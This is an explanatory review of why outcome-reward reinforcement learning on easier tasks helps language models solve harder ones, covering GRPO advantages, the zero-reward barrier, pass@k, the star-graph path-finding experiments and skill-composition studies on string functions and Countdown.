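# Skill learning and a smaller search space as explanations of why outcome-reward reinforcement learning transfers to harder tasks

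## Outcome rewards and the problem of tasks a model never solves

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further. One method for this further training is reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions to a set of problems, a program checks them, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where checking doesn't require a human judge. In the simplest form, the program checks only the final answer and doesn't score the steps leading to it.

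Outcome-reward training works as long as the model sometimes answers correctly. If it never solves a problem, it gets no reward and learns nothing from training on that problem. Several research groups have found that the model may begin to solve such problems if it also trains on easier ones of the same kind, but they explain this differently.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each state, which here is the model itself. Each action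 adds its token to the text, and the process stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A rollout is one complete response sampled this way during training.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible rollouts of just 20 tokens, and rollouts in reasoning tasks are often thousands of tokens long. Sampling finds correct answers only because a pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a tiny fraction of these sequences.

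An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Liu and colleagues give 1 to a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 to any other, so a lucky guess scores higher than a sound method with a mistake in the last line. Developers could instead reward each step, but such rewards take a lot of work to design and rarely carry over from one task to another, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

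### One update with numbers

The policy-gradient method trains a model to earn a higher expected reward. It samples rollouts and changes the model's parameters to make each rollout more likely in proportion to its reward. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x), where x is the question, y the rollout, R its reward and π the policy. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same weight R.

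This estimate is noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage, as the weight. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled tokens leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is because token probabilities always sum to one, so if every sampled token had the same weight, the updates would cancel on average.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), older methods need a second model, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline, and GRPO avoids this. GRPO subtracts the baseline from each rollout's reward to get its advantage, then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also divides each response's loss by the response's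 length. Liu and colleagues argue that both divisions bias the training. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits them and uses only the difference between a rollout's reward and the group mean.

If one of eight rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 1/8. Under Dr. GRPO, the correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. The table gives the advantages for other outcomes, with GRPO's for comparison.

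| Correct rollouts out of eight | Dr. GRPO, each success | Dr. GRPO, each failure | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | −1/8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1/8 | −7/8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Liu and colleagues object to two biases in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. GRPO also spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, which tends to make wrong answers longer.

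Suppose the outcome of a rollout depends on a single token, either A or B. Only A leads to the right answer, and the policy gives A a probability of 1/8. In a group of eight, suppose one rollout picks A. In the update, the success pushes A up with weight 7/8, and the seven failures push B down with weight 1/8 each, which also raises the probability of A. Averaged over the group, the gradient is +7/64 on the raw score behind A and −7/64 on the score behind B. A step of size 1 on those scores raises the probability of A from 12.5% to 15.1%, so the next group is a little more likely to contain a success.

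In a real rollout, thousands of tokens receive the same advantage, including those in wrong turns that the model later corrected. Averaging over many groups slowly separates the tokens that help from those that don't matter. A token that makes no difference to the answer appears about as often in successes as in failures, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel, while a token that helps appears more often in successes and becomes more likely. A reward for the final answer can therefore shape the intermediate steps, but only when there are successes to compare with failures.

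### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the reward term contributes no gradient. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) calls the state in which no rollout is ever correct the zero-reward barrier. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 would not help, because the group mean would also be −1. In the example with A and B, eight rollouts that all chose B would be fair evidence against B, but the update would leave B's probability unchanged.

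Many implementations, including Prakash and Buvanesh's, add a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This penalty doesn't help the model learn from tasks it never solves either. It is at its minimum when training begins, so its gradient is zero, and later it can only pull the model back toward the starting model.

If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 8%, and at 0.1%, only about one group in 125 contains a success. A model can therefore solve a task occasionally and still learn almost nothing from it.

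Many questions in common training sets provide no training signal, usually because the model always solves them. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sampled eight answers from the open model gpt-oss-120b to each of about 78,000 mathematics problems. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model failed 6.3% of them all eight times and solved the rest every time. For a strong model on a standard corpus, the zero-reward barrier therefore affects a small share of the problems, but the model would have the most to learn from these.

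A zero also does not prove that the model lacks the ability. It reflects the difficulty of the task only when other causes, such as a short length limit or an unsuitable prompt format, have been ruled out. Lu and colleagues raised the length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a subset of the corpus with many of the easiest problems removed, and the share of problems with no success fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Prompt format can matter even more. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 0.0% with one prompt template and 38.2% with no template. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises anyone whose reward is stuck at zero to first check the program that extracts the answer, the format reward and the variance within groups.

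### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers use pass@k to measure the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. For a single problem with success probability p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. For example, a problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@8 of 8% and a pass@256 of 92%.

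Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A rise in pass@1 alone may therefore mean only that the model more often solves problems it could already solve. However, a fall in pass@256 does not show that the model has learned to solve no new problems. In the same training run, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, even as the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

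When a model is said to have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, the number of earlier attempts matters a good deal. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard if the model fails it 64 times out of 64. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would meet that definition more than half the time, and 64 straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with success rates up to about 4.6%. With 256 straight failures, the limit is about 1.2%. Sampling cannot show that the true rate is exactly zero, so in practice "never solves" means that the rate is too low for the available rollouts to detect.

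### Easy tasks first, or easy and hard together

A curriculum puts easy tasks before hard ones. Parashar and colleagues use the example of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given integers by arithmetic to reach a target number. A puzzle with two integers requires little more than arithmetic, but with six the model must also estimate how far it is from the target and backtrack when an attempt fails. If training on one level stops before the next begins, the model may forget the earlier level or settle on short answers that work only for trivial puzzles. Parashar and colleagues therefore mix the levels and gradually shift the proportions from mostly easy tasks to mostly hard ones.

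Mixing easy and hard tasks throughout training is simpler than a curriculum because nobody has to choose when to switch. Parashar and colleagues correctly object that mixing introduces hard tasks too early, when they yield hardly any reward. Under group-based training, though, the main early drawback is wasted computation. Suppose half of each batch consists of tasks that the model never solves. Their groups have zero advantages, so the easy half determines the direction of the update, much as in the first stage of a curriculum. If the updated policy then begins to solve a few hard tasks, their groups start to contribute too.

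Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, observed this order when they trained on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. The problems with fewer digits became learnable first and then helped with the longer ones. Progress was steady when difficulty increased gradually, but large gaps between levels led to long plateaus, some of which ended in a sudden jump while others did not end.

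### What needs explaining

Easy-to-hard transfer is a gain on harder tasks from training on easier ones, and it does not always involve the zero-reward barrier. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and saw its accuracy on much harder benchmarks nearly double. Before training, however, the model already scored about 24% on those benchmarks, and 33% without the prompt template, so a good part of the gain was ability that the template had suppressed. Prakash and Buvanesh report a harder case, in which a model initially solved none of the target problems in a graph-search task. Mixing easier graphs into the training data was enough for it to learn to solve them.

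Such a result is puzzling because training provides no signal about the hard task until the model first solves it. The reward for an easy task doesn't show which steps were good, let alone which would help on other tasks. The model could get full reward on easy tasks with a shortcut that fails on everything else. Yet its success rate on hard tasks has to rise from almost zero to perhaps one percent before any hard task has produced a reward. From there, ordinary reinforcement learning can raise it further.

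The literature offers several explanations, and more than one could be right:

- Easy tasks teach skills, patterns of behaviour that the model can reuse; *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as breaking worked solutions into basic operations and recombining them.
- Prakash and Buvanesh add that a model which has learned to produce whole sequences of actions together has fewer alternatives to search through, and so comes upon a correct rollout sooner.
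- Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show in a simplified setting that a model can learn one general step-by-step procedure from short examples and run it for longer on harder ones.
- The model may carry out each step more reliably, which adds up quickly over a long solution: if errors are independent, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 12% to 82%.
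- Some of the gain may come from finishing in time, since Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that under tight token limits most of the change in accuracy reflected how often a model reached an answer before the limit cut it off.

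## The graph-search experiment and the explanation its authors proposed

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small path-finding puzzle to study whether language models can plan. Prakash and Buvanesh chose this puzzle for their work on the zero-reward barrier because they could adjust its difficulty and it requires no outside knowledge, such as theorems.

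### The star-graph task

The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a central node and several branches that never meet again. The model receives the edges as a scrambled list of number pairs, along with a source, which is always the centre, and a destination at the tip of one branch. It has to write out the path between them. One example has these six edges:

81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81, 124–199

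The source is the centre node, 97, and the destination is 252. The centre connects to 124, 285 and 81, but only the branch through 81 ends at 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. This size is called Degree-3-Path-3 because the centre has three branches and each path has three nodes, counting the centre. The hard task is Degree-10-Path-10, which has ten branches, ten nodes per path and 90 edges in the list.

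The only real choice is the first step, since every later node has a single onward edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path without any reasoning, and the models failed even on new graphs of the same size. In this kind of training, the model is given the correct path up to each node it has to predict. It can predict most nodes by looking up the edge from the previous one, so it never learns to look ahead, which the first step requires. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, though, because following the edges from the destination to the centre involves no choice. In the example, 252 appears only with 81, and 81 leads to 97.

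Prakash and Buvanesh let the model reason in writing before it answers, so it can follow a branch, find that it ends at the wrong node and try another. The model earns the reward only if its answer exactly matches the true path. Their only model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each run used four H100 GPUs for at most 24 hours or 1,000 updates, whichever came first. The model wrote five rollouts per question, each with at most 4,096 tokens.

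At the start, the model solves no Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, although picking a branch at random and following it without error would succeed one time in ten. So the number of branches can't be the only obstacle. The model must also make mistakes in following edges or favour the wrong branches. On Degree-3-Path-3, it starts at about 20%. Guessing would give 33%, because the prompt includes every node on the path except the middle one.

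### Four methods that stay at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh first trained the model on Degree-10-Path-10 alone, using four methods. One was Dr. GRPO, a plain outcome-reward method that they expected to fail without any initial success. The other three were recent methods that they expected to help when rewards are rare. The model never earned a reward in any of the four runs.

VinePPO estimates which steps of a rollout helped. It splits the rollout into steps and has the model finish the solution three times from just before each step and three times from just after it. If one of the three completions from before the step succeeds and two of the three from after it succeed, the step gets an advantage of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. When every completion fails, the step gets 0 − 0 = 0, so the method gives no reward signal, even though it is meant to give a dense reward, one for every step.

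Progress Rewards works similarly, but a separate policy, called the prover, writes the completions. Training adds the step advantages to the usual advantage for the final answer. By default, the prover is the starting model with four attempts at each completion, and it never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that they had trained to solve the task with the help of easier graphs. About 50% of the step advantages were non-zero with one prover and about 60% with the other, but the model still didn't learn the task. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

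Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. Noise may be another reason. The original method trains a neural network to estimate how promising each point in a solution is, and they replaced this network with three sampled completions. With so few samples, a prover that succeeds half the time both before and after each step would still produce a non-zero advantage for 69% of steps by chance. A high share of non-zero advantages therefore doesn't show that the signal is useful.

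Best-of-N-aware finetuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, here with N = 8, which should encourage varied attempts. Unlike Dr. GRPO, it changes the model even when every attempt fails, because each failed response carries its own negative weight. The updates then make the responses the model tried less likely without favouring any particular alternative. In these runs, the responses grew longer and turned into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

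The method also had trouble with Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO learns to solve, so its failure on the hard task is only weak evidence against encouraging variety in general. However, *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training the model directly for pass@k did not help with problems that it almost never solved, and larger values of k made the results worse.

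Several of the methods had no official code, so Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions, and a bug could have produced the same zeros. To check, they trained the model with all four methods on Degree-3-Path-3, where it succeeded about 20% of the time before training. All four methods solved the task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO, as in earlier work. This makes a serious bug unlikely and suggests that the methods need some initial success.

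### Which easier graphs help

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing the hard graphs with easier ones in equal parts.

| Training data | Result on new Degree-10-Path-10 graphs |
|---|---|
| Degree-10-Path-10 only | 0% |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-2-Path-5 | not solved |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-2 | not solved |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-5 | about 85% |
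| All four sizes | solved |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a model gets by solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. In its written reasoning, the model trained with Degree-2-Path-5 often explored two branches and then committed to an answer. With Degree-5-Path-2, it looked up an edge in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. A path of two nodes is just the source and the destination, so the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

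The habit of checking two branches can't fully explain why Degree-2-Path-5 failed to help. A model that reliably followed two of the ten branches would find the destination 20% of the time, so about two-thirds of groups of five rollouts would contain at least one success. Dr. GRPO could have reinforced those successes. The model must also have had trouble following branches in the longer list, which has 90 edges instead of 8.

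The length of the edge list may also matter. Degree-5-Path-5 has more branches than Degree-2-Path-5 and longer branches than Degree-5-Path-2, but it also has more edges, with 20 compared to 8 and 5. A Degree-2-Path-11 graph would also have 20 edges. Training on such graphs would show whether practice with longer lists is enough or whether the model has to learn to search many branches. Prakash and Buvanesh report no such comparison.

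For most tasks, the right difficulty is hard to know in advance, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available. When they mixed all four sizes in equal parts, the average training reward reached 1.0, so the model had learned to solve all of them. This mixture included Degree-5-Path-5, which had already been enough without the other two easy sizes. The very easy graphs did no harm, but the mixture still has to include some tasks of a suitable difficulty.

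### Skills as a way to search less

In a single paragraph, Prakash and Buvanesh write that they "believe there may be an interesting connection to skill learning". They suggest that the easier graphs let the model learn skills from outcome rewards alone, and that it then uses these skills on the harder graphs.

They use "skills" to mean correlated actions, and cite a tutorial on reinforcement learning by Benjamin Eysenbach. For a language model, such a skill is a pattern of tokens that the model tends to complete once it has started. For example, after writing the first edge of a branch, the model may become very likely to write each following edge until it reaches the tip.

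Skills would also make a correct rollout easier to find, because the model would have fewer alternatives to search. A model with skills searches "in the space of skills rather than in the raw space of tokens", where it would have to find thousands of suitable tokens one at a time. If it has a dependable routine for checking a branch, for instance, it only needs to decide which branch to check next and when to stop. Prakash and Buvanesh call this a reduction in the effective action space.

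Prakash and Buvanesh give two examples of useful skills: "traversing down a branch to a leaf node without hallucinating and then backtracking", and exploring all the branches one by one. Both are part of searching outward from the centre, although working back from the destination would take fewer steps. They warn that these descriptions are anthropomorphized. In their view, the training process determines what counts as a skill, and a skill need not match anything a person would name.

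The failed mixtures fit this explanation reasonably well. Degree-2-Path-5 gives no practice in exploring many branches, and Degree-5-Path-2 gives no practice in following a long one. But Prakash and Buvanesh did not test the explanation. They did not measure whether the model's tokens became more correlated, whether it had fewer likely alternatives at each point, or whether it used the same patterns on small and large graphs. Their evidence about skills comes from reading the model's reasoning, and they do not report how often each habit appeared.

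### High accuracy before any training on hard graphs

One result from the experiments with Progress Rewards is directly relevant to this explanation. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one of the stronger provers on Degree-5-Path-5 alone. Its training data included no Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, yet it solved around 65% of them. The other prover, trained on an equal mixture of the two sizes, solved around 85%.

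Prakash and Buvanesh don't state how many attempts per graph they sampled to get these figures. They give them as the accuracy of the trained models, which suggests one attempt, but the provers they built from these models used the best of four. If the figures are also best-of-four, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 23% where they report 65%, and 38% where they report 85%.

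Either way, the model had already passed the zero-reward barrier on the hard graphs before it trained on any of them. With five rollouts per group, more than 99% of groups would contain at least one success at a success rate of 65%, and 73% would at a rate of 23%.

Training on the easier graphs alone took the model from 0% to 65% on the hard graphs, and including hard graphs in the training data added about 20 points. Prakash and Buvanesh propose that skills help because they make a first correct rollout on the hard task easier to find. But a model with a 65% success rate finds one almost immediately, which leaves little for a search on the hard task to accomplish.

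A smaller search space could still have mattered earlier, while the model was learning to solve Degree-5-Path-5. It also describes the trained model fairly well, since a model that usually writes a correct search has few other likely outputs. But it doesn't explain why behaviour learned on lists of 20 edges works on lists of 90.

A search that checks whole branches one at a time, in no special order, covers about 50 edges on average before it reaches the destination. If the model searches this way and cannot recover from a mistake, it must make errors on fewer than 1% of edges to succeed 65% of the time. In that case, it must have learned a procedure from the easier graphs that it can run with very few errors for much longer than those graphs required.

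### Other models and other tasks

These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh expect other models to behave the same way on tasks that are hard enough for them, but they did not test any. They also leave open whether the findings extend to mathematics or programming.

In a blog post about the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention that, besides adding easier graphs, training the model first on correct solutions from a stronger model helped it get past the barrier. They left this method out of the comparison because it can bias later training toward the kind of solution in those examples.

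Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, come closest to a replication. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on larger star graphs, with 25 branches and 20 nodes per path. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts at each of the 50 test graphs. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed 4% of the time, so this model also did worse than guessing. Tiwari and colleagues attributed this to a strong preference for wrong branches.

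They used no easier graphs. With plain outcome-reward training, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 updates and then began to rise, so the barrier in their experiment was not absolute. At 256 rollouts per update, the model had produced about 64,000 rollouts by then, enough to find successes far too rare for the initial test to detect. The prompt may also have helped, because it instructed the model to find out which neighbour of the source leads to the destination before choosing a branch.

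Tiwari and colleagues shortened the wait to about 50 updates by having another language model revise the prompt based on failed attempts. With the revised prompts, the model solved only a few graphs at first, but those successes were enough for training to build on. The experiment didn't include mixtures of easy and hard graphs, so it doesn't test Prakash and Buvanesh's main finding.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports similarly long waits in mathematics, where hard problems often stay unsolved for many updates and then abruptly become solvable. A run that has stayed at zero may therefore have ended too early. Prakash and Buvanesh allowed up to 1,000 updates, four times the wait that Tiwari and colleagues observed, but they used a smaller model and fewer rollouts per question. Their runs without easier graphs did not cross the barrier within that budget, but longer runs might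 have.

Qu and colleagues trained on a mix of easy and hard math problems and found no meaningful transfer. They combined 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model could ultimately solve fewer hard problems than if it had trained on those alone. The result was even worse when the easy problems were ones it solved about 60% of the time.

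Their explanation is ray interference, where training tends to keep improving the tasks that already earn rewards and so holds back progress on the others. They examined it in a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem interfered less, but the model still needed many more updates than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

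The difference may come from how much the easy and hard tasks have in common. A search procedure that solves Degree-5-Path-5 also solves Degree-10-Path-10 if the model can run it for long enough. Mathematics problems can resemble each other and still require different ideas, and Qu and colleagues chose their related problem by text similarity. If so, adding easier tasks should help when the hard task is a larger version of the same problem, but there is much less reason to expect this when it requires a new idea.

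## The view that easy tasks teach reusable skills

Prakash and Buvanesh took their idea of a skill from Eysenbach's (2025) tutorial *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which is about agents that learn without any task to solve. By his count there are about 10^17 different paths across New York City, yet people who have seen only a tiny fraction of them find their way, because the paths share patterns. An agent that has to act for a long time before any reward arrives can't try every behaviour either. Eysenbach therefore asks how to compress the space of possible behaviours so that the agent can search it quickly.

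### Skills as settings of a knob

His answer is to give the policy an extra input, z. One value of z might make a simulated robot walk left, and another might make it walk right. A skill is a value of z together with the policy that turns that value into actions. Once the agent has learned these skills, it can approach a new task by trying different values of z, or by running several in sequence, instead of working out every action from scratch.

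The agent learns to behave differently for each value of z by training alongside a second network, called the discriminator. For each episode, the program draws a random z and runs the policy with it. The discriminator then predicts z from the states the agent visited, and the policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is better. Because the agent generates its own rewards this way, nobody has to supply a task.

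In mathematical terms, the game maximizes the mutual information between z and the trajectory τ, which is the record of the episode:

I(τ; z) = H(z) − H(z | τ)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before seeing the trajectory, and H(z | τ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely settings, H(z) is 3 bits. If all eight settings produce the same behaviour, the trajectory gives no information about z, so H(z | τ) is also 3 bits and the mutual information is 0. If each setting produces a different behaviour, the trajectory identifies z exactly and the mutual information is 3 bits. The program draws z from a fixed distribution, so H(z) is constant and training only has to reduce H(z | τ). Reducing it makes each skill predictable and spreads the skills over different states.

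Skills must make the search easier as well as cover many behaviours. Eysenbach points out that z could be the full list of the network's parameters. It could then represent every behaviour without any training, but it would be no easier to search than the original space. He also argues that success should be measured by how quickly the agent can solve new tasks, not by the number of skills.

Outcome-reward training of a language model has no z and no discriminator, and its reward comes from a task. It doesn't reward the model for keeping its behaviours distinct. If anything, it narrows them, as in the run by Chen and colleagues in which pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose slightly. The closest equivalent to z is the beginning of a routine, such as the first edge of a branch, because it makes the following tokens predictable.

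The objective would also be hard to apply directly to language models. Eysenbach warns that one version works poorly in practice because the discriminator uses actions instead of states. A language model's state includes its own earlier actions, so the model could make eight skills perfectly distinguishable by starting each skill's responses with a different word.

The idea that carries over to language models is that a small set of reusable behaviours can make new tasks easier. The argument is that problems of the same kind share parts. When a model solves an easy problem by a method that also works elsewhere, the update makes that method more likely on that problem and wherever similar text comes up. A trick that suits only one problem earns rewards only there, so over many problems the reusable methods gain the most.

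Suppose solving a hard problem requires using a method four times, and the model uses it correctly 10% of the time. If the uses are independent, the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easy problems raises the 10% to 60%, the model succeeds on 13% of attempts and starts to earn rewards on a problem it had almost never solved.

A controlled experiment with string functions suggests that, contrary to this simple version of the argument, practising the parts separately is often not enough.

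### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts quotation marks around every character. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on up to Level 6. To solve func_15(func_16("aab")), the model has to work out that the inner function gives "ab" and then put each letter in quotation marks.

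The experiment separated learning the functions from learning to combine them. The first stage taught the functions through rejection fine-tuning. The experimenters showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's code, sampled solutions and kept the correct ones. They then trained the model to reproduce these solutions without the code in the prompt, so it had to memorize what each function name meant.

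In the second stage, the model received only the functions' names and trained with GRPO and an outcome reward. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other. The model had learned every test function in the first stage, but it had never trained on combining them.

Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy to about 90% on Level 1, but accuracy stayed below 25% on Level 2 and near zero from Level 3 on. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to about 15% on Level 4, although the training included no problems at either level.

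Errors on single functions can't easily explain the poor result of the first run. If the model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and the errors were independent, it would solve 81% of Level 2 problems. Some of the shortfall could come from intermediate strings unlike any in the first stage, but most of it probably arose because the model didn't carry the result of one function over to the next. Before training on pairs, the model often ignored the composition or misunderstood how the functions related, which supports this reading. After training on pairs, these errors became much less common, and 55% of the failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

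Even so, the model was far from chaining functions reliably. If it had handled each function correctly 90% of the time, it would have solved 73% of Level 3 problems and 66% of Level 4 problems. Its actual results correspond to a per-function accuracy of about 67% on Level 3 and 62% on Level 4.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model learns to combine skills only if training rewards combining them. They use this to explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found that models seldom combined mathematical skills trained separately. However, the model in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained on six separate skills in a programming task and then fully solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), even reinforcement learning on combinations of skills brought no improvement unless the earlier supervised training had included some combinations.

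The starting success rate may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some Level 2 problems, so training on pairs had successes to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in a similar task, accuracy stayed below 3% when training went directly to chains of four functions. After a supervised warm-up on compositions, it reached about 50%, or 61% when all the functions preserved the string's length.

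#### Comparison with imitation

In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same Level 2 problems, but it improved Level 3 accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training on correct compositions was therefore not enough to teach the model a procedure that worked on longer ones.

However, the two methods differ in more than one way, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The fine-tuning used a fixed collection of correct solutions, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the updated model and also makes wrong solutions less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, attributes a similar gap mainly to selectivity rather than the amount of exploration. Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, many of them invalid, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid procedures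 that the model could reuse.

#### Transfer to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice in composing strings helps with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the first section. They taught a model the basic Countdown skills by supervised training, but used only string compositions for its reinforcement learning. The model then reached 35% on Level 3 Countdown problems.

No string function is useful in Countdown, so the model must have learned something more general, which Yuan and colleagues call a compositional skill. What it learned could be a habit of finishing one step and writing down the result before starting the next. The accuracy figure also can't rule out something less specific, such as writing longer and more careful solutions.

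"Skill" therefore has two meanings in this study. An atomic skill is the ability to predict the output of one named function, and the experimenters fixed these skills when they wrote the functions. A new skill is a strategy for combining atomic skills. Transfer depends on this second kind, but Yuan and colleagues inferred it from accuracy and types of error, and did not identify separate units inside the model.

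### Countdown solutions as trees

A chain of functions becomes harder only by becoming longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that this kind of difficulty mixes up two abilities. They distinguish length generalization, which is repeating a known procedure more times, from compositional generalization, which is arranging familiar parts in a new structure without making the problem longer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model that had only learned to work from the innermost function outwards could solve Level 4 by repeating that procedure for two more steps.

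Park and colleagues used Countdown to separate the two. In their version, the model has to use every number exactly once. Given 2, 3, 8 and 9 and the target 14, one solution is 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3. As a tree, this has an addition at the top, with the number 8 as one branch and (2 × 9) ÷ 3, which equals 6, as the other. The second branch solves a smaller puzzle, "make 6 from 2, 3 and 9", and contains a solution to a still smaller one, "make 18 from 2 and 9".

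So a model that can solve three-number puzzles can reuse this ability on four numbers if it sets 8 aside and tries to make 6 from the other three. Park and colleagues treat each such subtree as a skill, choosing the split as another kind of skill, and the four arithmetic operations as the atomic skills.

They replaced the numbers with letters and merged expressions that differ only in the order of interchangeable terms. The example becomes A × B ÷ C + D, with the shape [3] + [1], meaning three numbers to the left of the main operation and one to the right. They then built training data in which all patterns appeared about equally often. The usual way of generating puzzles favours simple sums because it can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one.

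Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression and 0.1 for the right format. The models' pass@32 was between 68% and 75% on five-number puzzles and between 41% and 45% on six-number puzzles, though they had not trained on either size.

The models were much less reliable than these figures suggest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model soon produced most five-number patterns at least once, but for many of them it took much longer to reach 80% precision, Park and colleagues' threshold for calling a pattern reliable.

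#### Patterns the model had never practised

To test for new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The untrained model could already write such expressions, but rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them. After training on the remaining patterns, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the missing ones correctly, first the three-number pattern and then the four-number ones.

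Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reused parts it had learned elsewhere. The smaller pattern came before the larger ones, which fits that explanation. But they classified only the final answers, not the reasoning the model wrote before them. A model that tried many expressions and checked each one would also arrive at new patterns, and it would probably find the shorter ones first, because there are fewer three-number expressions to try. A record of which sub-results the model worked out along the way would help to distinguish reuse from this kind of search.

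#### Which shapes are hardest

The models first learned balanced trees, in which the main operation joins two pairs of numbers. Unbalanced trees took longer to learn, and those with the complicated part on the right were usually the hardest. For four-number puzzles, the table gives the precision for each tree shape, which is the share of answers with that shape that were correct.

| Shape | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
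|---|---|---|---|
| [3] − [1] | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| [2] − [2] | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| [1] − [3] | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| [3] ÷ [1] | 77% | 77% | 83% |
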